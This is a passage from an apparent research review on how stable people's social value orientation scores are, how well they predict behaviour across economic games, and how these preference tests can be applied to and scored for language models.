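| Dictator game | One week in | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Slider | Six months in | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | Six months in | 0.79 | 0.74 |
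| Conscientiousness | Six months in | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Openness | Six months in | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Neuroticism | Six months in | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Extraversion | Six months in | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Frei and colleagues conclude that the slider is much more stable than single games and less stable than personality traits. The table supports the comparison with games. Their comparison with personality overstates the gap, because it sets the slider's stability of 0.58 over four years against the stability of traits over three and a half. Over matching waves, the slider's stability is within 0.02 of that of agreeableness, the trait closest to it in meaning.

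Frei and colleagues cite other studies in which longer personality questionnaires showed a similar range of stability. Over four years, stability for the full Big Five ranged from 0.64 for conscientiousness to 0.74 for extraversion. The "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' expense, reached 0.81. People describe themselves in these questionnaires, and their self-image may be more stable than their choices.

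### Why six answers are steadier than one

Much of the slider's advantage over the games comes from asking six questions. Suppose that each answer reflects a lasting tendency plus noise, and that the noise differs from answer to answer. When a researcher averages several answers, the noise partly cancels out and the tendency remains. If single answers correlate at r from one test to the next, the average of k such answers correlates at

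k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With the dictator game's 0.45 and six rounds instead of one, it gives 0.83.

Frei and colleagues also report each slider item's correlation over two years. The six correlations average 0.46, almost the same as for a single dictator game. The combined score's correlation is 0.64, lower than the 0.83 that the formula predicts. One reason is that a real change in someone's values, or a bad mood on the day of the test, pushes all six answers the same way, so averaging can't remove it. Another is that the items differ in what they measure.

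Frei and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0, which are the earlier example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by 20. Choices in this game also vary with what each player expects the other to do. A person who cooperated in 2015 and defected in 2019 may have lost trust in strangers on the internet without caring any less about them.

### Whether to consider others, and how much

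The slider items differ a good deal in stability.

| Item | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist to competitor | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Individualist to prosocial | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Individualist to altruist | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Prosocial to competitor | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Altruist to prosocial | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Competitor to individualist | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Frei and colleagues point out that in the four items with steadier answers, people choose whether to take the other person's benefit into account at all. In the other two, people choose between two degrees of generosity or between two ways of putting themselves first. The researchers conclude that people have a stable tendency to consider others or not, but the form this takes depends more on the situation.

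Part of this pattern may arise because people's answers to some items barely differ. In the competitor-to-individualist item, the other person can receive anything from 15 to 50 points, but the Dutch participants gave 48 to 49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 to 5. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few careless marks can reorder the whole ranking and lower the correlation, even if nobody's preferences have changed. The same is true of the altruist-to-prosocial item, where most people choose the equal split or something close to it. Frei and colleagues also found that people's answers to that item did not change more when the tests were further apart, which would be surprising if their preferences were drifting.

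Spite is the least reliably measured preference, because so few people show it. On the prosocial-to-competitor item, where test takers gain nothing by hurting the other person, answers from repeated tests correlate at only about 0.4 to 0.5. A single spiteful answer is therefore weak evidence about a person, and detecting spite would take many more items of that kind.

### Drop-outs, practice and memory

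All of these figures depend on who comes back, because the correlations will be higher if careless or changeable people leave the study. Neither panel showed that people with low angles were consistently more likely to leave, but careless or changeable people still might have been. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues tested this more directly and found that people who had switched category were no more likely to drop out afterwards.

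Younger people dropped out of the American panel more often. Frei and colleagues' tables show that those missing from the last wave were 33 on average, against 39 for those who took part (their text mistakenly says the opposite). Younger people's angles also changed more, so their dropping out probably made angles look more stable than they would have in the full original sample. This bias is likely to be small, because the effect of age was under half a degree per decade.

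Correlations between measurements rise as people get used to the slider. People using it for the first time may misread an item or change their approach halfway through. In the Dutch study, the correlation between neighbouring months rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded about 16% of answer sets as inconsistent in January and 11% in June. This fits growing familiarity, although drop-out could produce the same trend.

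When de Matos Fernandes and colleagues used a stricter filter to exclude inconsistent answers, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.90, but the number of people fell from 230 to 103.

Memory can also inflate test-retest reliability. People who remember always choosing the equal split can do so again without weighing the payoffs, and they may want to appear consistent. This effect should be strongest over short intervals, and it might help explain the 0.915 that Murphy and colleagues found. Yet reliability was only 0.72 among people retested after an hour, who should have remembered their answers best.

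### Rank order and average level

A correlation does not reflect a change that everybody shares equally. If every person's angle fell by exactly ten degrees, their ranking would be unchanged and the correlation would be 1, although the whole group had become more selfish. To detect such a shift, researchers have to compare the group's average angle over time. The stability of this average is called mean-level stability.

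In the American panel, the average angle fell from 24.5 degrees at the start to 22.7 after four years. Using regression, Frei and colleagues estimate a decline of about 0.6 degrees a year. Among people who took part in all six waves, the average fell from 23.5 to 22.0, which was not statistically significant. Ageing is an unlikely cause, because older participants scored slightly higher than younger ones. Frei and colleagues suggest the cause may be growing familiarity with the task, or outside events such as changes in the economy. Familiarity doesn't always lower scores, since the Dutch participants also took the test up to six times and their average rose from 27.3 to 28.0.

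Outside events can shift the social attitudes of a whole population. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, followed 1,262 smallholder households from 2019 to 2022, through the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust in other people and perceptions of generosity declined and stayed lower for three years. These measures are not slider scores, but if everyone's slider scores fell by a similar amount, the rank correlation between years could stay the same.

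The average can stay steady while individuals change in opposite directions. In Frei and colleagues' regression, individual trends had a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees a year around the average decline. Someone one standard deviation below the average trend would lose 2.7 degrees a year, and someone one above it would gain 1.6.

A correlation also depends on how varied the group is. The same regression estimates a standard deviation of 12.0 degrees between people and 7.2 degrees for each person's scores around their own trend. Differences between people therefore account for 12.0² / (12.0² + 7.2²), or 0.74, of the variance. In a group with a standard deviation of only 5 degrees between people, the same scatter would give 0.33, and the test would look unreliable even though each person was as consistent as before.

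### The counterpart for one AI model

A test-retest correlation requires several subjects, so a tester can't calculate one in the usual sense from repeated runs of a single AI model. The tester can still report the model's average angle and the spread of single runs around it, both in degrees. For people, the one-week correlation of 0.79 and a spread between people of about 14 degrees imply a spread of around 6 degrees within each person. A model with a smaller spread than that across runs is more repeatable than a typical person.

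A repeatable score would not by itself show that the model has a preference. A program that always picks the first option gets the same score every time. A program that answers at random gets widely varying scores on single runs, but its average over a hundred runs will usually fall within 3 degrees of 22.6. Averaging reduces noise in a model's score, as it does in a person's, but does not remove any fixed bias.

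For a model, the counterpart of mean-level change is a shift in its average angle after a change such as a new wording, stated recipient or model version. A model could give perfectly repeatable answers under each of two wordings and still shift by 10 degrees between them, which would be more than five times the average drift in the American panel over four years.

Testers could restore a rank order by measuring many models, or one model under many persona prompts, on two occasions. The correlation between the two occasions would then depend heavily on which models or personas they chose. Adding a few personas instructed to be ruthless or saintly would widen the spread of scores and raise the correlation, without making any of the answers more stable.

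The distortions from memory and drop-out also have counterparts when retesting AI models. A model that sees its earlier answers in the same conversation can copy them, as a person might from memory, so each retest should start a new conversation. Discarding refusals and unreadable answers resembles drop-out, and the remaining runs may make the model look more consistent than it is.

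## How far one person's concern for others carries between situations

A person's slider score changes little over a few weeks and only moderately over years. But the score is of limited use unless it also predicts what the person does in other situations, such as when a partner can respond or the choice no longer looks like a test.

### From test scores to games

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between people's social value orientation and their cooperation in social dilemmas. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.317 across 39 studies with 5,521 people. The largest analysis, *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), also covers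 games that are not social dilemmas. It found a correlation of 0.26 across 248 samples and 42,779 people, the highest of the 51 personality traits it examined. The three analyses share an author and overlap in the studies they cover, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Murphy and colleagues found a similar correlation for the slider itself, 0.239 with choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among 100 people.

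Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could be from 0 to 0.53. Part of this variation comes from which game a study uses.

| Game and role | Correlation with social value orientation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustee | 0.40 | 6 |
| Dictator game | 0.32 | 37 |
| Social dilemmas | 0.28 | 182 |
| Trust game, trustor | 0.27 | 15 |
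| Ultimatum game, proposer | 0.24 | 24 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | −0.03 | 25 |

A fixed weight on the other's payoff would produce much of this pattern. Dictators and trustees decide the outcome alone, so only concern for the other player or a sense of obligation limits what they keep. Proposers and trustors must guess what the other player will do, so a selfish person may be generous out of caution. An ultimatum responder with any angle between 0 and 90 degrees should accept every positive offer, so scores in that range should not predict whether a responder accepts.

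Thielmann and colleagues also found that scores predict cooperation better when the players' interests conflict more sharply. This fits the two prisoner's dilemmas worked through earlier, where players needed a smaller angle to cooperate when cooperating meant giving up less of their own payoff. In that situation, people with little concern for others cooperate too, so scores are less useful for predicting who will cooperate.

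Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in those that did, which suggests that people act more consistently with their test answers when no money is at stake. However, in the later analysis, which controlled for the type of game, payment made a significant difference only for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, not for social value orientation.

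Thielmann and colleagues warn that the correlation is probably inflated because the tests themselves consist of hypothetical, game-like choices. That makes the correlation of 0.32 with the dictator game surprisingly low, since a test of social value orientation is little more than a series of dictator games.

### What a correlation of 0.3 says about one person

If half of a group is prosocial and half of the group cooperates, a correlation of 0.30 between the two means that 65% of the prosocial people cooperate, compared with 35% of the others. That difference would matter a lot to someone choosing a hundred partners. But predicting one person's choice from whether they are prosocial would be right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

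For choices that vary by amount, such as contributions to a public good, the score accounts for 9% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Knowing a person's score reduces the typical error in predicting their contribution by less than 5%.

Noise in the games explains some of this. A single choice is a poor sample of what someone usually does, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the game's test-retest reliability corrects for that. Thielmann and colleagues cite reliabilities of around 0.70 to 0.80 for repeated play of the same game, which would raise their correlation of 0.26 to only about 0.30. Frei and colleagues found a much lower reliability, 0.33, for a prisoner's dilemma repeated after two years, which would raise the correlation to 0.45. Using that figure overcorrects, because it counts two years of real change as noise, and it still leaves about four-fifths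 of the variation to other causes.

### What players expect of each other

One of those other causes is what people expect their partners to do. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.626 between expecting cooperation and cooperating, about twice the 0.317 correlation between social value orientation and cooperation. Prosocial people also expect somewhat more cooperation from others (a correlation of 0.207). Pletzer and colleagues estimate that this difference in expectations accounts for 0.121 of the 0.317, and that the remaining 0.196 is separate from expectations.

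Selfish players who expect others to cooperate tend to cooperate more themselves, rather than exploit that cooperation. In ten samples, Pletzer and colleagues found that expectations and cooperation correlated at 0.684 among prosocial people and 0.581 among individualists and competitors, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The weighted sum cannot explain this, since in the first of the earlier prisoner's dilemmas it led the agent at 20 degrees to do the opposite. Inequality aversion at least predicts the right direction. A player who defects against a cooperator ends up 5 points ahead, and one who cooperates with a defector ends up 5 points behind, so a player who dislikes unequal payoffs will want to match the partner's choice.

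A correlation does not prove that expectations cause cooperation, because people who defect may excuse themselves by saying that others would have done the same. Pletzer and colleagues reply that in an earlier review of 104 studies, by Balliet and Van Lange, the correlation was equally strong whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who already means to defect can prepare the excuse in advance. Balliet and Van Lange also found that trust was as closely related to cooperation in one-shot games as in repeated ones. One-shot games offer no future cooperation to protect, so long-term self-interest is unlikely to be the main reason trusting people cooperate.

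### The same people in several games

A stricter test fits a person's preferences in one game and uses them to predict the same person's choices in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with a standard formula for inequality aversion:

U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. They estimated α, the dislike of being behind, from the lowest ultimatum offer each person would accept. They estimated β, the dislike of being ahead, from 21 choices between two options. One option was always to keep £20 and leave the other person with nothing, and the other was an equal split that rose from £0 each to £20 each. The average person switched to the equal split at about £11. The two options are worth the same to that person at this point, so 20 − 20β = 11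 and β is about 0.45.

The same β can be used to predict choices in other games. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, a player who has seen the partner cooperate can also cooperate, which gives them £14 each, or defect, which gives the player £17 and the partner £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the player, compared with 14 for cooperating, so a player with β above 0.3 should cooperate. In their public goods game, contributing £1 costs the player 30p and reduces any lead over the partner by £1. A player who expects the partner to contribute should therefore also contribute if β is above 0.3.

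Blanco and colleagues found that the formula predicted the behaviour of the group fairly well but often failed for individuals. For example, if 60% of a group have a β above the threshold and 60% cooperate, the group prediction is perfect, but if cooperation is unrelated to β, the formula is right about only 52% of individuals. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula picks up different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. Their final sample was 61 people, who played each game once, so noise must account for some of the failures.

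In *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) used a statistical model to sort people into three types, which stayed stable over time. People of the first type are strongly altruistic. Those of the second are moderately altruistic and do not repay kindness. Those of the third put a large negative weight on the other person's payoff when they are behind and are otherwise selfish. In the 2016 version of the paper, they reported that knowing people's types substantially improved predictions of their choices in additional games, while separate estimates for every individual added little or nothing. This is probably because individual estimates contain a lot of noise, which pooling similar people removes.

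In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (2021), Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues also found that preferences carry over between situations. They used the Equality Equivalence Test to measure attitudes to unequal splits in a large and varied sample of the Danish population. These attitudes predicted play in a trust game and a public goods game better than any of 21 other variables. Because the experiments were spread over more than a year, they suggest that part of the preference is stable across both games and time. However, the best of 22 predictors may still be weak, since even the best of 51 personality traits had a correlation of only 0.26.

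In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) make the broadest claim for consistency. They collected decisions from more than 1,400 people and found that those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, and to score higher on self-reported and real-effort measures of helping outside the games. Cooperation did not correlate with willingness to punish people who broke norms.

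This last result helps to reconcile them with Blanco and colleagues, who estimated α from rejected ultimatum offers. Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, so α may measure a readiness to punish that has little to do with cooperation. The size of the general tendency also matters. Thielmann and colleagues put the typical correlation between different games at around 0.40, based on studies they selected. Dividing this by the reliability of a repeated game, 0.70 to 0.80, gives 0.50 to 0.57. If a single tendency links the games, it accounts for just over half of the lasting differences between people in any one game. The remaining lasting differences are specific to that game, and they are large enough to make many predictions about individuals wrong.

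Some of this game-specific part may reflect how players see the game. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) found only partial support for their predictions about personality and cooperation, and questioned whether all such games make players notice a conflict between self-interest and concern for others. A player who does not notice the conflict has no reason to act on that concern.

### Outside the laboratory

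Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more and did more to protect the environment than individualists and competitors. However, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found weaker links in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*. They compared participants' choices in several games with the same people's social behaviour in field situations and their own reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both poorly.

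A single favour or donation is an even noisier sample of someone's conduct than a single game, because mood, hurry and the particular cause all affect it. Suppose a test correlates at only 0.1 with each of 20 kind acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another. The test would then correlate at 0.26 with the total number of acts, about the same as with behaviour in games. People can therefore have a modest general tendency to be kind even if their single acts are hard to predict. But single acts are still hard to predict, so nobody should rely on a game to forecast what a particular person will do on a particular day.

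### Small changes that alter giving

Changes to the dictator game can alter giving, even though the recipient has no say and the dictator has nothing to predict. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List gave both players some money and let the dictator share an extra $5. About 70% of dictators gave something. In a separate group, where dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, only about 35% gave anything.

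Someone who gives $1 in the first version prefers that to giving nothing, and both options are still available in the second. A person who cared only about the two payoffs would have little reason to stop giving when a less generous option is added. A norm explains the change more easily, because giving nothing looks selfish when it is the meanest choice available but restrained when the person could also take the recipient's money.

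Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient. In the basic version, dictators could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. The $6 option was equally likely to be worse or better for the recipient, and dictators could find out which at no cost by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click. When the $6 option was worse for the recipient, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

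A dictator who wanted the recipient to do well would have clicked to reveal the information, since it was free and could change the best choice. Many of the dictators who split the money equally in the basic version probably did so to avoid being openly unfair. If so, their weight on the recipient's payoff, and therefore their angle, was lower than their choice implied.

Both experiments compared different groups of people. They show that average giving falls when the setting changes, but not whether the people who give most in one version would also give most in the other.

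### Whose payoff is at stake

In the slider, people usually divide money between themselves and an unspecified stranger. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) used its six items to measure two different weights. For the individual-level score, people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group. For the group-level score, they divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, and received none themselves. The second score is necessary because a purely selfish person treats every recipient alike when their own money is at stake, so the ordinary slider can't be used to tell which group that person favours.

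In the first of five studies, 156 German students took both tests twice, two weeks apart. The groups were the students' own faculties, engineering and business. Retest correlations were 0.66 for the individual-level score and 0.58 for the group-level score. The two scores correlated with each other at 0.54 in the first session and 0.43 in the second, which Böhm and colleagues interpret as evidence of two related but separable preferences. Correcting for the imperfect retest correlations raises these figures to 0.87 and 0.69, so the two preferences may overlap more than they first appear to. Some of that overlap could come from answering habits, since both tests use the same items.

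The clearest evidence of separation seems to come from 111 Nyangatom, members of a small-scale society in Ethiopia that has violent conflicts with its neighbours. Their two scores did not correlate at all. But 100 of the 111 fell into the same group-level category, mildly favouring their own side, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation.

Behaviour in conflict games supports the distinction better. Böhm and colleagues put 193 fans of two rival German football clubs into groups of three. Each fan could keep some money or pay it into a pool that helped their own group and harmed a group of rival fans. They could not help their own group without harming the rivals. Fans with higher individual-level scores paid in more, so those who would count as more prosocial on the ordinary slider did more harm to outsiders. Fans who valued outsiders and insiders more equally paid in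 less. Together with age and gender, the two scores explained 12% of the variation in payments.

A study of 425 American Democrats and Republicans added a second pool, which helped the player's own group and harmed nobody. High scores on both tests were associated with paying into this peaceful pool, and the two scores explained 21% of the variation in those payments. Together with age and gender, the scores explained 4% of the variation in payments to the harmful pool.

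In another study, 236 Americans took both tests for the pair of groups they saw as most in conflict, such as Christians and Muslims, and again for the pair they saw as least in conflict. The average group-level angle was 18.5 degrees for the high-conflict pair and 21.2 for the low-conflict pair. The individual-level angle was nearly the same for both, at 24.7 and 25.1 degrees. The weight people put on the outsiders depended slightly on who the outsiders were, but how much they gave a member of their own group did not.

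Trust in close relationships does not seem to carry over to generosity towards strangers either. Van Lange and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who felt secure with those close to them were more prosocial on a test involving strangers. In *Social value orientation and attachment* (2019), IJzerman and Denissen used newer measures of attachment and found no such link among 879 students.

### Changing preferences, or changing beliefs and norms

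These findings could mean that the weight people give to others itself changes with the game, the framing and the recipient, or that each person has a fixed weight but acts differently because expectations, norms and random error vary between situations.

The pattern across games favours the view that each person puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs. As this view predicts, scores predict behaviour best where concern for others has most room to affect the choice, and they don't predict ultimatum responses. The evidence on expectations also supports this view, because expectations vary between situations and are strongly related to cooperation, so cooperation could vary even if preferences didn't. Noise partly explains why scores predict individuals' behaviour only weakly, but the corrected correlations are too low for noise to be the full explanation.

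The experiments by List and by Dana and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Recipients in a dictator game cannot act, so expectations about their play cannot explain why giving fell, and random error would not push so many people in the same direction. The remaining explanation is norms. In the model that Niszczota and Antoniou describe, people feel discomfort when they give less than the norm requires. Their sensitivity to the norm could stay fixed while the norm changed with the available options. The stable trait would then be partly a wish to meet expectations of decency, and concern for the other person's payoff would be a smaller part of it than the giving suggested.

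The explanation from norms is also hard to test if researchers can assume afterwards that the norm changed, because any change in behaviour would then fit a fixed preference. Ratings of appropriateness like Niszczota and Antoniou's, but for dictator games with and without taking, would show whether the norm shifts enough to explain the fall in giving.

The evidence that a person's weights really change is strongest when the recipient changes. In the American study of high- and low-conflict groups, the same people answered the same items, and nobody could respond to their choices. One could still describe each person's preferences as fixed by assigning a separate weight to every kind of recipient. But that description makes testable predictions only if researchers measure the weights in advance, and a single slider score for an unnamed stranger provides only one.

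On balance, people seem to have a modest general tendency to weigh others' payoffs, but beliefs and norms often matter more in any one choice. To separate the two accounts properly, researchers would have to have the same people play several versions of a game, making many choices in each, and record what they expected and what they thought appropriate every time. Such an experiment would be much cheaper to run on language models.

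## Giving language models the tests designed for people

Giving a language model a preference test is easy, but turning its answers into a meaningful score takes some care.

### From prompt to score

A model receives the test as text, usually split into a system prompt that sets the scene and a user prompt that contains the task. For the dictator game in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt is just "Standard allocation experiment." In the user prompt, the model receives a sum of money, may transfer any part of it to an anonymous participant, and must state the amount it transfers as a whole number of dollars. In one version the model must give only the number, and in another it must first reason step by step.

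Language models write in small units called tokens and compute a probability for every possible next token before picking one. The simplest way to score a model is to have it answer the same question many times and average the answers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, reset the model's context before every repetition so that it couldn't copy its earlier answers. They began with 100 repetitions of each prompt and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

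The alternative to sampling answers is to read the model's probabilities directly. Saponara and colleagues numbered the nine options in each slider item and recorded how likely the model was to begin its reply with each number. They then computed the angle for each of the 531,441 possible sets of answers to the six items and weighted it by the set's probability, which gave them a distribution of angles. The method works only if the model answers without reasoning first, whereas many agents reason before they act. Saponara and colleagues also used only the five most likely tokens, so at least four of the nine options always counted as impossible.

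Whichever method the tester uses, a probability of 0.9 for an option measures only how strongly the model favours it under one prompt, not what the model would choose under another.

### An early attempt with assigned values

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the slider to test how well models could follow an assigned value. They told eight models, including GPT-4, to adopt an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive outlook, then measured how far each model's angle fell from that outlook's target. Models came closer to the prosocial target than to the competitive one. The researchers suspected that safety training makes models avoid competitive answers, but noted that balanced splits are also easier to find.

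Their sample transcript shows how a misunderstanding can look like a preference. A model instructed to be altruistic reached the item in which its own payoff is always 85 and the other participant's ranges from 15 to 85. It chose 85 for itself and 50 for the other participant, then explained that it had given the other participant 85 and kept only 50. It had mixed up the two numbers, but the slider formula would score the answer as unwillingness to give more even when doing so would not reduce its own payoff.

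### The slider under two prompts and two orders

Saponara and colleagues gave the slider to four GPT models, two Qwen models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4, without assigning them an outlook. In the "blinded" prompt, the model was a participant and had to choose what it most preferred. In the "unblinded" prompt, it was an expert and had to predict what a participant would most prefer. The researchers ran each prompt with the options in the standard order and in reverse.

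The average angle was higher when models answered as experts than as participants. Most models moved only a little, but with the options in the standard order, GPT-5.4 went from a self-interested angle as a participant to a prosocial one as an expert. Reversing the order lowered the average angle across models. It lowered the angles of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised that of GPT-5.4.

A score that changes with the order of the options is a stronger reason to doubt a preference than one that changes with the prompt. A model prompted to answer as an expert is answering a question about other people, so GPT-5.4 could consistently favour itself and still correctly predict that many people don't. Reversing the options changes no payoffs, so it shouldn't change the score. A tendency to choose options near the top of the list would explain the fall in Gemma 4's score, since always choosing the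 first option gives 30.5 degrees in the standard order and 14.7 in reverse. A tendency to choose options near the bottom would explain the rise in GPT-5.4's score.

Every model's average angle fell between 8 and 37 degrees, the range of the most common scores in the human sample. This is only slightly reassuring, because random answers average 22.6 degrees, near the middle of that range.

### Default scores and default play

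The same eight models also played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. The shared sum starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player who ends the game gets 75% of the sum, and the other player gets 25%.

| Turn | Who decides | Payoffs if that player takes (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 |
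| 4 | B | 40, 120 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 |

If B passes on turn 6, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and 140 each in the fair-end version. A purely selfish B takes on turn 6 in either version. A purely selfish A who foresees this takes on turn 5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so A takes on turn 1 and the game ends. Concern for the other player can change this in the fair-end version, where B loses 40 points by passing on turn 6 and A gains 80. Under the weighted sum, B should pass if its angle is above 26.6 degrees. In the zero-end version, B should take at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, because passing hurts both players.

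Without an assigned outlook, the models played very differently. GPT-5.1 passed on every turn of the fair-end version. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, almost always took from turn 3 onwards. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the model for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but have no direct evidence. Each model played similarly in both versions, whereas people responded to the prospect of a fair ending.

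The models' default slider scores did not predict how long they let the game continue. This is weak evidence against a link, because with only eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The correlation between people's social value orientation and their cooperation is only about 0.3, so the study could have detected only a much stronger link than the one found in people.

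### Acting on somebody else's preferences

Saponara and colleagues then had the models play as particular people. Their human players had also taken the slider and had given 56 different sets of answers. In the prompt for each set, the researchers listed the six items with that person's choices, stated the resulting angle and category, and told the model to act accordingly. They weighted the results by how common each set of answers was among the human players.

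The error is the average gap, over the six turns, between the model's probability of taking and the rate at which people took. Averaged across models, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version. The average reduction per model was 25% in the zero-end version and 36% in the fair-end version.

The assigned angle changed the models' choices as expected. On turn 3 of the fair-end game, a model assigned 8 degrees takes about 70% of the time and one assigned 37 degrees about 35%, according to a curve fitted to all the models' choices. On the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing ruins both players, higher angles made taking slightly more likely.

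Even so, tossing a coin on every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did in the zero-end version. In the fair-end version, five of the eight models beat the coin. The default strategies were often all or nothing, so mixing 56 profiles would bring a model closer to people just by making its play less extreme. This can't explain the orderly effect of the angle, but it probably explains some of the fall in error.

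A close match also doesn't prove that a model understood the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the fair-end version, with an error of about 0.1, but it had less than a 23% chance of passing the full comprehension test, which asks how many points each player gets after certain moves. It may have responded to the word "prosocial" in the prompt without working out how passing in the game would affect the payoffs.

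Saponara and colleagues distinguish between having a stable social preference and being able to turn a given preference into suitable moves. Their models showed little sign of a stable preference but some ability to act on a given one. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) also found that assigned angles affect play. In its simulation of the game Port of Mars, players with selfish angles were far more likely than players with prosocial ones to ask for more resources than they offered.

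The ability to act out a preference is enough for researchers who want to simulate people, and it is useful to developers who want to set an agent's priorities with a persona prompt. But it doesn't show how the agent will treat other parties when its instructions don't specify this, as most everyday instructions don't.

### Self-reports, word sorting and forced choices

A tester could also ask models directly how altruistic they are. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models' self-reports with their choices and their results on an adapted implicit association test. For the self-report, models rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For the choices, they picked between a selfish and a generous option in 17 dilemmas, each presented three times. For the association test, they sorted 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest".

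| Measure | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association score (−1 to 1) | 0.873 | 0.596 | 0.998 |
| Self-report (rescaled to 0–100%) | 77.5% | 45.2% | 92.2% |
| Generous choices | 65.6% | 47.9% | 85.4% |

No two of these measures had a statistically significant correlation. The association score correlated with choices at 0.22 and with self-report at 0.34, and self-report correlated with choices at 0.36. The 95% interval for the correlation between self-report and choices runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so self-reports might be useless for predicting models' choices, or they might predict them better than most psychological tests predict people's.

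The association test probably doesn't measure anything about a model's preferences. The human version relies on reaction times. If people sort words faster when "self" shares a key with pleasant words than when "other" does, the difference is supposed to reveal an attitude that they might not admit to. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric scored them on where they put each word. The positive words included "generous", "selfless" and "altruistic", and the negative ones included "selfish", "greedy" and "self-serving". Sorting these words only requires knowing what they mean, so even a thoroughly selfish agent that knows them would score close to 1.

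Andric acknowledges that the scores reflect explicit associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes, but concludes that the models "know" altruism is good. The task doesn't show this, because a model can classify "generous" as other-interest without approving of generosity. There was little reason to expect the scores to predict choices.

The comparison between self-reports and choices is more interesting, but the two percentages measure different things. Andric interprets the 11.9-point gap as a tendency of models to overestimate their own altruism. However, the 77.5% is an average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 converted to a percentage, not a prediction of how often the models would choose the generous option. More demanding dilemmas would have widened the gap even if the models were the same. A fairer test would have each model predict its own choices in the same dilemmas,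 which Andric recommends for future evaluations.

The choices have problems too. In a pilot study, every model always chose a third, balanced option. Andric removed this preferred answer to bring out differences between models. In the prompt, the model was advising a friend, so the friend would make any sacrifice that generosity required. Some dilemmas, such as whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, involve more than generosity. With only 17 dilemmas, changing one answer moves a model's score by about 6 points, while the standard deviation between models was just 8.8.

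The reasons that a model writes immediately before choosing are more closely tied to its choice. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, studied eight older models and found that they were more likely to choose generously after mentioning fairness or altruism, and less likely after mentioning self-interest. Because a model generates its choice as a continuation of its written reasons, those reasons are not independent evidence of a motive.

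### The equal split

Most models give away more than people do in the dictator game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, most of the eight models typically gave exactly half, while people give about 28% on average. When models did not split equally, they tended to give more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B more often kept the larger share.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the ten open models it tested also offered close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) gave random personas to GPT-4o and a range of open models, and found that most of the models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. People's gifts are more spread out, with 36% giving nothing and 17% giving half. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

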